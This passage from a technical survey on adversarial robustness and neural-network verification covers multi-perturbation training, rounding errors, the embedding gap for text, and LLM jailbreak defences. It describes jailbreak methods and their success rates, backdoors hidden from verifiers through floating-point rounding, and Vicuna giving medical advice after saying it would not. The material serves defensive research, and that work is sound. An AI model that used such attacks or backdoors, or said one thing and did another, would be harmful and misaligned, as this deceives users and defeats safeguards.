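A fixed final layer can enforce a rule about the outputs at a single input, such as "every shark is a fish", without any bound or search. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), in *MultiplexNet*, built such a layer for any combination of "and", "or" and "not" applied to linear inequalities. Suppose that an output must be at least 2 or at most −2, and let z be the number that the network would otherwise return. With a function g that is never negative, such as log(1 + eᶻ), the layer offers two versions:

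- g(z) + 2, which is always at least 2
- −g(−z) − 2, which is always at most −2

For z = 0.5 these give 2.97 and −2.47. The network also learns which version to use, and because both are legal, even a bad choice cannot break the rule. The amount of computation depends on the formula, because the layer needs a list of alternatives joined by "or", and a rule that joins ten two-way choices with "and" can expand into 1,024 of them. Flinkow et al. point to newer layers that handle curved or disconnected sets of legal outputs.

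The program can check a premise about the inputs each time it runs, so the premise need not be an obstacle. For the gliding drone, a final layer could test whether the drone is far above the line and, if so, keep the output at or above 0.187. But the output might then jump where the premise becomes true, which would break the drone's Lipschitz property.

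## What the guarantee leaves out: other perturbations, new inputs and computer arithmetic

A network proven robust can still fail in use. The proof covers only the changes, inputs and property that an engineer chose, and it usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact real numbers. Rounding has a tiny effect on ordinary networks, but an unfamiliar kind of change to the image can remove nearly all of their robustness.

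### Training for one change, testing on another

The chosen distance determines which changes the region contains. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 lets every colour value change by up to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so an ℓ1 limit of 7.84 lets an attacker change seven values from 0 to 1 and leave almost everything else alone. The ℓ∞ box contains the ℓ1 ball only if the ball's radius is at most 0.016, so a proof for the box covers hardly any of these concentrated changes. It also doesn't cover movement, because shifting a white digit sideways by one pixel on a black background changes some pixels at its edges by almost the full range.

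Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against one kind of attack and tested them on others. Some of these attacks were spatial: they rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels.

| Trained against | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ1 attack | Accuracy under spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
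| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| ℓ∞ | 71% | 19% | 9% |
| ℓ1 | 53% | 66% | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 0% | – | 83% |

Robustness to ℓ1 changes carried over fairly well to ℓ∞ changes, but not the other way round. ℓ∞ training gave almost no protection against rotation.

A larger ε does not solve the problem. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them in six ways not used in training, such as simulated fog, simulated snow and elastic warping. In the next table, a score of 100 means a network did as well against an attack as networks trained on that attack. The last column averages the scores for the six unfamiliar attacks, and ε is on the 0–255 pixel scale.

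| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Score against unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Up to ε = 4, ℓ∞ training helped against the attacks in every column. Between 4 and 16, the network became more robust to ℓ∞ changes but less robust to the kinds it hadn't trained on, so a researcher who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would have seen steady progress. Training with ℓ2 did better, though its score of 50.7 is about half of what training on each attack would achieve.

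Measured robustness also depends on the size of the test attack. One ℓ2-trained network seemed to resist small elastic warps but failed against larger ones. An earlier study by the same team, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), ran 32 attacks of five types and found that training against elastic warping sometimes made a network less robust to other changes.

### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

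Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once. They used an example from Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature equals the class (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and each of 900 weak features equals, on average, a tenth of the class value.

As before, an ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.2 can reverse the means of the weak features but not the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but has nothing left for the weak ones. Now compare two groups of inputs:

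- After the ℓ∞ attack, inputs of class +1 have a strong feature of +1 in 95% of cases and weak features with mean −0.1.
- After the ℓ1 attack, inputs of class −1 also have a strong feature of +1 in 95% of cases and weak features with mean −0.1.

The groups have identical distributions, so a classifier that is right on a fraction a of one group is right on only 1 − a of the other. The same argument works with the classes swapped. Accuracy averaged over the two attacks is therefore at most 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer. For example, a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% under the ℓ∞ attack and 0% under the ℓ1 attack. One that averages the weak features scores 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack and 99.8% under the ℓ1 attack.

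The proof for rotations and shifts uses a similar idea. The attacker moves the strong feature to a different place among the weak ones, where the classifier cannot easily find it. The more places the attacker can choose from, the closer the average error must come to 50%.

Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the conflict is unavoidable for real images, which are much more complicated than this. Their experiments with networks trained on several attacks give a better idea of how large the conflict is.

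### Training against several changes at once

The simplest method runs every attack on each training image, then trains the network either on the most damaging result (the "max" strategy) or on all the results. Either way, the computing time is proportional to the number of attacks.

The table shows accuracy when the attacker can use whichever of two attacks works on each image. The last column gives the accuracy of the weaker of the two specialist networks, which is the best a single network could do if resisting one attack did not conflict with resisting the other.

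| Data and attacks | Trained on ℓ∞ only | "Max" strategy | Best possible without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or spatial | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ or spatial | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

The conflict caused a loss of five to eight points here, far less than the theorem's worst case. Engineers who know which changes to expect should therefore include them all in training.

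Training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together on MNIST went much worse. The network withstood all three on only about half of the images, although separate networks trained against each attack did well against it. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the failure to gradient masking. To resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, the first layer learned to ignore any pixel below that brightness, with units of the form max(0, x − 0.3). An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a black pixel past 0.3, but the gradient is zero below that value, so PGD missed violations that gradient-free attacks found. The one-ReLU example that defeated PGD earlier has the same shape.

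An attacker can also combine changes, for instance by rotating an image through half the allowed angle and then adding half the allowed ℓ∞ change. Such mixtures lowered the accuracy of the "max" network from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this difference from linear classifiers, for which a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes is never more damaging than the stronger of the two alone.

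*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) merged the separate attacks into one search. At each step, the method tries a move for each distance and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Maini, Wong and Kolter suspected that random restarts would lower Tramèr and Boneh's scores, but Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Researchers are still proposing defences against mixed attacks, including RAMP (2024) and *TaFD* (2026).

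### Inputs that nobody has checked

Even if the engineer has chosen the right kind of change, a local proof covers only the balls around particular data points. A new input is rarely inside one of these balls. For example, 7s handwritten by two people differ by whole strokes. Some pixels are black in one image and white in the other, so the ℓ∞ distance between the images is close to 1.

Engineers therefore use the share of test images around which the network is robust to estimate how often it will be robust around new inputs. The estimate is reasonable if the new inputs come from the same source as the test images, but it is an average and gives no guarantee for any particular input.

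Robustness on the training images is a poor substitute for this estimate. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks for two attacks reached 100% accuracy in training, but at most 65.7% on attacked test images. The difference is called the robust generalisation gap, and it is usually much larger than the gap in ordinary accuracy. (Robust overfitting widens it late in training.)

A calculation with the weak features alone shows one reason. Suppose a linear classifier weights each of the 900 features by the average of feature times class over its training examples. The attacker may move every feature by 0.05.

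| Inputs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 training examples | 100% | 99.9% |
| New inputs, weights from 100 examples | 98% | 81% |
| New inputs, weights from 1,000 examples | 99.8% | 92% |
| New inputs, exact weights | 99.9% | 93% |

The correct weights are all 0.1, but estimates from 100 examples have random errors of about the same size, which add noise to the score of every new input. A clean input has an average margin of 9, so the noise usually doesn't change its classification. The attack removes more than half of that margin, and the same noise then causes many more mistakes. The problem doesn't show up on the training examples because the weights include their random variation, which roughly doubles their margins. In this example, robustness therefore needs more data than accuracy does, which is consistent with the large gains researchers have made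 by training on generated images.

### Properties that hold for every input

A global property would cover new inputs as well, but classification robustness cannot hold globally for any network that uses more than one class. If we gradually turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the network's answer must change at some point, and two inputs just on either side of that point get different answers even though they are much closer together than ε.

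Confidence-based robustness avoids this by allowing the answer to change where the network is unsure:

for all x and x′, if |x − x′| ≤ ε and the confidence at x is at least κ, then x and x′ get the same class

If this property were proved, a program could check the network's confidence on each new input and immediately determine whether the answer is stable. But the property concerns two inputs, so the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network over the whole input space.

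*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes a way to do this with Marabou. Because Marabou can't handle softmax, the method uses an approximation, and with three classes the resulting confidence can be off by up to 0.171. To prove the property for a confidence threshold of κ = 0.9, the verifier therefore has to prove it for 0.729. The method can also check global fairness. In one case it proved fairness for confidence above 0.999 and found violations below 0.969, but left the values in between undecided.

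A network that is never confident satisfies the property trivially, just as an if-then statement is true when its premise is false. The paper argues that nobody wants such a network anyway. Overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because a network that is confidently and consistently wrong also satisfies the property. This is possible because the property compares the network's answers only with each other.

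Network size is the main practical obstacle to verifying global robustness. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), local verifiers can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for confidence-based global robustness could handle at most tens. The paper introduces a faster method based on zonotopes, geometric shapes that represent how the values in a network depend on one another. For larger networks, the built-in Lipschitz limits described earlier are more practical.

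Another approach gives up certainty and estimates how often robustness fails. Suppose that 3,000 inputs drawn independently from some source all pass a local verifier. If at least 0.1% of the source's inputs would fail, all 3,000 would pass less than 5% of the time. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) develops a statistical method of this type. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed drawing the inputs from a generative model, which can supply far more images than a test set. In both cases the estimate applies only to the source that was sampled. If a generator never draws a 7 with a bar through it, the estimate doesn't cover such 7s.

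### When the property itself is wrong

A proof is of little use if the region contains images that should have a different label. On black-and-white digits, an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 is fairly safe, because black pixels stay below 0.3 and white ones above 0.7, so rounding recovers the original picture. The ℓ1 limit of 10 that Tramèr and Boneh used on MNIST is riskier. It allows an attacker to turn ten black pixels white, which may be enough to close the open top of a 4 so that people read it as a 9. The property still requires the answer "4", so a network that correctly answers "9" is marked wrong, and adversarial training teaches it to ignore a stroke that distinguishes the two digits.

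This happens with photographs too. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that more than a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 images their best network got wrong were invalid for this kind of reason. Kang and colleagues limited the size of each of their attacks partly to avoid images that confuse people. They noted that a network's accuracy can stay above zero on such images, which means it sometimes gives the original label when people no longer can. A high score at a large ε may therefore reflect too little sensitivity to changes in the picture.

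The opposite mistake is to leave out changes that don't affect the label. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of the scale moves every pixel value by about 25 out of 255, about three times the usual limit of 8, but the object in it stays the same. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists weather, lighting, sensor faults, blur and changes of viewpoint among the conditions that vision systems must handle. It also describes printed patches and stickers that attackers put on real objects. A patch covers few pixels but can change them by any amount, so it isn't confined to a small ℓ∞ ball.

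An engineer can define the region for some of these changes by their cause instead of by pixel distance. For example, Kang and colleagues' fog attack runs a gradient search over the settings of a program that draws fog. Property-based training could use the same kind of region, but success would show robustness only to fog as that program draws it.

Regions can also include inputs that never occur. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 1 or 0. Handling the two values separately makes verification much slower, so engineers usually allow everything from 0 to 1. A verifier may then report a violation at 0.97, a meaningless value for that input. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that steps such as resizing an image or rescaling a measurement happen outside the network, so a proof about the network alone doesn't cover mistakes in them.

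### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume that the network calculates with real numbers. But networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first. If it adds first, it rounds 100,000,001 down to 100,000,000, and the result is 0.

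A proof can therefore fail if the margin it establishes is smaller than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such failures:

1. They dimmed a test image until a complete verifier could only just prove robustness around it.
2. They used the verifier to find the input in the ball with the smallest margin.
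3. They made random changes of about 0.0000002 to the pixels of that input until rounding tipped the network into a wrong answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from the fastest method, which also rounds least accurately. Whether a network is robust at a given input can therefore depend on the program that runs it.

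In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed networks for which rounding makes the verifier's answer wrong. The verifier can report that such a network is robust even though it contains a backdoor, meaning that a secret trigger in the input changes its behaviour. Other researchers have built backdoors that appear only when the computer adds numbers in a particular order or at a particular precision.

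Jia and Rinard's failures involved images they had specially dimmed. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found failures around unaltered test images, within each image's certified radius.

Rounding is still unlikely to matter for an honestly trained network at the usual ε. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three such networks with a Lipschitz certifier that itself makes no rounding errors, and found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search of the certified test images found none. Most images pass the check by a margin far larger than the possible rounding error.

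An attacker who supplies the network can remove this protection. Murray added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the next layer subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, and the certificates don't change. But 32-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers near a million in steps of 0.0625, so the network loses the fine detail of each value. Accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates at radius 0.3 were now false. The same change produced 204 false certificates on images of clothing and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 total. The true counts may be higher, since the search may have missed some.

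### What verifiers do about rounding

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger ball than necessary does not rule out failures caused by rounding, because a network can amplify its own rounding errors, as Murray's altered networks do. A sound method has to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the ball and subtract that amount from the margin.

Murray's certifier does this, and it rejected every false certificate in his experiments. It also certifies fewer images, by an amount that depends on the data. The share of certified images fell from 95.7% to 95.5% on MNIST, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's rounding errors in higher precision before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0%. With 64-bit numbers, the correction didn't reduce the share of certified images. With 16-bit numbers, which some hardware uses to save time and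 energy, the certifier couldn't certify any images.

Few other tools account for rounding in the network. Murray reports that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several other leading verifiers assume real arithmetic throughout. ERAN, an older verifier, can allow for 32-bit rounding, but when it did, it lost most of its proofs on three of five networks, even in a version that Murray adjusted in its favour.

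Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network, which fixes the order of the operations. Manino, Farias and colleagues tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). In its basic setting, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, CBMC, solved 371 but reported 121 violations that did not exist. The networks had at most 170,000 parameters.

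Networks that calculate only with integers avoid most of these difficulties, because integer addition gives the same result in any order. Developers often convert networks to 8-bit integers to make them faster. The verifier must then analyse the converted network, and the most widely used verifiers are not designed for integer arithmetic.

The annual verification competition changed its rules in 2026 to deal with rounding. Previously, the organisers accepted a violation if its input lay outside the region by no more than a small tolerance. This enlarged the region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for finding a violation. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to lie exactly inside the region, and they run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the violation condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its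 points, but the organisers don't use that result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that in borderline cases the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network.

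## Text inputs and language models

Unlike a slightly changed image, which is still an image, a slightly changed sentence vector usually corresponds to no sentence. Researchers can still search over such vectors, train on them and prove properties about them, but the results are hard to connect to the sentences that people write.

### The embedding gap

A text classifier first uses a large network, the embedding model, to turn each sentence into a vector called an embedding. The embedding model is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. A smaller network then classifies the vector. Sentences are isolated points in the space of vectors. For example, no sentence lies a thousandth of the way from "Are you a robot?" to "Are you a person?"

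Suppose the law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks. An engineer could use a verifier to prove that the classifier recognises every vector in a ball of radius ε around the embedding of "Are you a robot?" as such a question. If the ball contains no other sentence's embedding, the proof covers only the original question. "Am I speaking with a person?" means almost the same thing, but its embedding may lie far outside the ball. And if the embedding model places an unrelated sentence inside the ball, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies that sentence.

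Researchers call this mismatch between vectors and meanings the embedding gap. Cordeiro and colleagues split the proof an engineer would like into three steps:

1. The network has a stated property over a region of vectors.
2. Any network with that property handles the real inputs correctly, once the program adds the steps that turn inputs into vectors and outputs back into answers.
3. Any larger program that contains such a component behaves as required.

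A verifier proves only the first step. For text, the second step requires showing that the vector for every relevant sentence lies in the region, but nobody can list all the ways of asking a question.

The first step is still useful on its own. If a proof shows that the classifier labels every vector in a region "question about identity", then every sentence whose vector falls in that region gets the same label, including sentences nobody has typed yet. An engineer can check an existing sentence by running the classifier, so the value of the proof depends on how many future sentences fall inside the region.

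### Boxes built around paraphrases

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, estimated this number for two sets of sentences. Half of the 6,800 sentences in the first set are questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and about half of the 2,917 in the second are medical questions. The classifier took 30 numbers as input and had a hidden layer of 128 units.

Casadio and colleagues compared ε-cubes (ℓ∞ balls) with boxes built from paraphrases. To build a box, a program rewrites a sentence several times by adding typing errors, changing words or rephrasing all of it. It then embeds all the versions and uses the lowest and highest value of each coordinate as the box's limits. For example, three versions embedded at (0.20, 0.50), (0.25, 0.40) and (0.30, 0.10) give a box of 0.1 by 0.4. A cube centred on the first version needs ε = 0.4 to contain the other two,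 and its area is 16 times as large. They also rotated the coordinates so that the boxes fitted the data more tightly.

The next table gives results for an ordinarily trained classifier, checked with the verifier ERAN. "Inside" is the share of newly generated rewordings that fall in any of the regions, including regions that ERAN did not verify.

| Region | Identity: proved | Identity: inside | Medical: proved | Medical: inside |
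|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Paraphrase boxes | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but almost useless, because only 10 of 11,209 medical rewordings fall inside them. The medical paraphrase boxes have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet ERAN verified ten times as many of the boxes, so a region's shape matters as well as its size. Programs produced the rewordings by altering the original sentences, so the table does not show how many questions from new users would fall inside the regions.

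### Training inside the boxes

Casadio and colleagues then ran adversarial training with PGD inside the paraphrase boxes, using a separate step size for each coordinate because the boxes are much wider in some directions than in others. For comparison, they trained some networks with PGD inside cubes of ε = 0.05 and others with paraphrases added to the data. The table shows the share of regions that Marabou verified. The last row uses word changes for the identity questions and whole-sentence rewrites for the medical ones.

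| Training | Identity: cubes | Identity: word boxes | Medical: cubes | Medical: rewrite boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8% | 11.7% | 38.0% | 61.6% |
| Added sentences with typing errors | 0.7% | 13.9% | 1.1% | 49.7% |
| PGD in cubes | 18.5% | 41.9% | 62.6% | 66.2% |
| PGD in typing-error boxes | 7.4% | 41.9% | 51.7% | 76.6% |
| PGD in word or rewrite boxes | 12.2% | 45.1% | 57.5% | 82.2% |

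In Casadio and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain in robustness came from PGD's search, although they conclude that knowledge of meaning is the main reason robust training works for text. Adding paraphrases without a search helped little or did harm, while PGD in plain cubes produced large gains on both data sets. Running PGD in the best paraphrase boxes instead added another 3 to 13 percentage points for identity questions. For medical questions, it added 2 to 4 points on boxes built from typing errors and 16 points on boxes built from rewrites. None of the PGD methods changed test accuracy by more than about 1.3 points.

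The choice of verifier mattered at least as much. For the best medical network, ERAN verified 57.4% of the rewrite boxes, Marabou 82.2% and α,β-CROWN 88.4%.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

A paraphrase box is a correct specification only if the paraphrases keep the original class. Two people checked a sample of paraphrases that the chatbot Vicuna had written. They judged that the label still applied to 78% and 70% of the rewritten identity questions, and to 88% and 74% of the medical ones. One original question was whether feeling emotions "makes you a computer or an actual human". Vicuna changed this to "makes it a machine or a person", so the question was no longer about the chatbot.

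Casadio and colleagues also checked whether the boxes contained sentences from the wrong class. At most 3 of the 3,400 identity boxes did, and none of the medical boxes did. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a shortened insult that the embedding model had placed among the questions about robots. This check can find errors only among the sentences tried.

In these later experiments, Marabou proved 73.5% of the best network's boxes for the medical data and 21.9% for the identity data. The proved boxes contained 70.6% of the medical rewordings and 21.7% of the identity ones. However, these rewordings appear to be the same ones used to draw the boxes. If so, the second pair of figures mainly reflects the first and adds little evidence.

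A verified classifier can still serve as a filter in front of a chatbot. It recognised identity and medical questions much better than Vicuna did when instructed to recognise them itself. Vicuna's F1 scores were 0.55 for identity questions and 0.64 for medical ones, compared with 0.93 and 0.94 for ordinarily trained classifiers. Vicuna sometimes gave medical advice after saying that it could not.

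### What robustness means for a language model

A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. Engineers usually want the model's behaviour to satisfy a property such as "for every way of asking for help with a serious crime, the model does not provide the help". A prompt that makes the model violate such a property is called a jailbreak. No formula defines a harmful reply, so researchers usually use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded.

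A judge model's verdict has no convenient gradient, so training uses a stand-in. Each harmful request comes with two fixed replies, a refusal and a harmful answer. The attacker changes the input to make the harmful answer more probable. The model then trains to lower

−log p(refusal) + log p(harmful answer) + ordinary loss on harmless conversations

with both probabilities computed on the attacked input. The last term is needed because a model that refuses everything would do well on the first two.

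Unlike in the min–max objective for images, the attacker and the model optimise different losses. The second term has no lower limit, so reducing the harmful answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion still lowers the loss by 13.8, though it makes no practical difference. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the gradient of each of the first two terms by a thousand once that term's loss falls below a cut-off.

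### Searching over prompts, embeddings and activations

The most direct approach trains on prompts that an attack finds. In R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, the region is the set of all strings of a fixed length added to the request. With 32,000 possible tokens and 20 positions, there are about 10⁹⁰ such strings. The search uses gradients to pick candidate token swaps, but it has to run the model to test them. Each example takes 2,565 forward passes.

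Xhonneux and colleagues instead let the attacker move the vector of each token in the prompt within a small ℓ2 ball. Ten gradient steps are then enough, and the whole training run needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. One version, CAT, uses the loss above. Another, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

where h measures how much the model has shifted from the harmful answer towards the refusal, relative to the original model on the unattacked prompt. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should be e², or about 7.4, times the original ratio. A finite target leaves the model no reason to push the shift further.

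The embedding gap applies here too, because the attacked vectors usually match no text. The region also excludes prompts with added tokens, so a low loss inside it does not imply a low loss on those prompts. Experiments are needed to show whether the protection carries over to real prompts. Fine-tuning a model with CAPO but without the attacks did not improve robustness, so the search for attacks did matter. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under continuous attacks and under a token-swapping attack. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a comparison of only four models would produce.

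*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) moved the attack deeper into the model, to the activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute. The attacker changes the activations at four layers spread through the network, only at the prompt's token positions and within a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer. The attacker uses PGD to search for the changes that make the harmful answer most probable.

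| Training attack | Region | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Found prompts | strings of fixed length added to the request | token swaps suggested by gradients and tested on the model |
| Continuous embeddings | an ℓ2 ball around each prompt token's vector | ten gradient steps |
| Internal activations | an ℓ2 limit on the changes at each of four layers | PGD |

An attack on activations can help against a backdoor whose trigger the engineer does not know. A search over prompts may never find the trigger, but changing the activations directly may produce the same internal state without it. Sheshadri and colleagues used this method to remove such backdoors more effectively. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which ordinary adversarial training strengthened a backdoor.

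### Attack success and helpfulness

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, both with and without attacking its embeddings and activations during training. The table shows how often each test attack succeeded.

| Test attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
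| Repeated rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the reply for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a token search | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG, another token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues with a token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Adding attacks to training lowered the attack success rate on every test where refusal training alone had not already brought it to zero. The last column shows results with both kinds of attack added at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. The score on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The judge used to identify successful attacks was unreliable. When Sheshadri and colleagues read the replies, they estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were false alarms. But they also found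 working jailbreaks by hand.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that one small model trained with CAPO withstood all three of their main attacks on every request. They tested 40 requests, so the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7% for any one attack. On the model Zephyr, attacks that rewrite the request succeeded 40% of the time after R2D2 training and 10% after CAT. The same attacks still succeeded often against two other models after CAT. A larger ε made the model more robust but less useful, and at the extreme the model was useless.

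That loss can be hard to measure. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", because the harmful requests in its training data were also commands, but it answered polite questions, including harmful ones. It had learned a grammatical pattern instead of the intended rule, much as classifiers trained with rules satisfied them by making the premises false. Standard exams missed the problem because researchers ran them without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model refused mainly when that formatting was present.

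### New attacks

A defence trained on known attacks may fail against others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested this with AlphaSteer, a module that corrects a model's activations while it runs. After AlphaSteer was trained on three families of attack, the success scores for those families ranged from 1.5% to 8.4%. The average was 29.6% for three families left out of training. Adding these families to the training data reduced their scores to between 6.8% and 7.8%.

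Their own module trains without jailbreak prompts. The inner search starts from a model's activations as it refuses a request, and looks for directions that make the model comply and that the current module corrects poorly. The outer step trains the module to push the altered activations back towards refusal and to leave harmless ones alone. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six families of attack. All six are established attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how well the module would resist an attack designed for it.

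The range of training prompts can also be too narrow. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to the outer average in the objective, because a thorough search around a few thousand prompts does not reach the rest of the language. They therefore generate more varied prompts with a second language model and run continuous attacks on those. They report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

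Leading commercial models remain vulnerable too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models agreed that it had worked. The models resisted most attacks, and simple disguises of the request almost never worked. Automated attacks that adapted to the model's replies caused most of the failures. Newer versions were not always more robust. The study tested finished models, so it does not show what any particular training method contributed.

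Comparisons between models also depend on the judge. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that their ranking changed with the measure of success and that size did not predict robustness.

### Extra reasoning at run time

Another defence is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Zaremba and colleagues in which longer reasoning reduced the success rate of many text attacks, in some cases almost to zero. It helped much less against altered images, one set of which fooled OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

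McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model can still follow its instructions on attacked inputs, and that adversarial training makes this possible. They tested three models that read both images and text. The prompt told each model to trust a written description if the image conflicted with it. They added computation by repeating the description. The table gives the average number of PGD steps an attacker needed to force a wrong answer.

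| Model's adversarial training | ε = 16/255, no description | ε = 16/255, five repeats | ε = 64/255, no description | ε = 64/255, five repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | attack failed | attack failed | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text helped the extensively trained model most. The lightly trained model gained much more when the attack was small. However, each repeat also restated the correct answer, so part of the gain may come from emphasis rather than computation.

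A second experiment used written reasoning on 200 attacked images. Accuracy rose from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% with light training, and from 62.0% to 73.0% with extensive training. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But the three gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 images, and testing each gain separately does not show that they differ. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, which fits the hypothesis better.

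All these tests attacked images, so they do not show whether the effect of reasoning against text attacks depends on adversarial training in the same way. McDonald and colleagues, citing work by Wu and colleagues, note that longer reasoning can also increase the risk if an attacker can see the reasoning or the model acts on its own.

### Which parts of a specification exist

Engineers can use Marabou or α,β-CROWN to prove that a small text classifier assigns the correct class to every vector in a box. The proof covers only the classifier, not the embedding model that turns sentences into vectors, so it does not show that the box corresponds to the sentences it is meant to represent.

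Researchers cannot define the set of all prompts that ask a language model for the same harmful thing, so they use a ball of embeddings or a set of added strings instead, which they can define exactly. They also approximate the condition, using two fixed replies in training and a judge model in testing. There is no proof that any of the language models described here meets the condition throughout the region, because the training methods minimise the loss that a search finds and do not compute an upper bound on the loss across the region.

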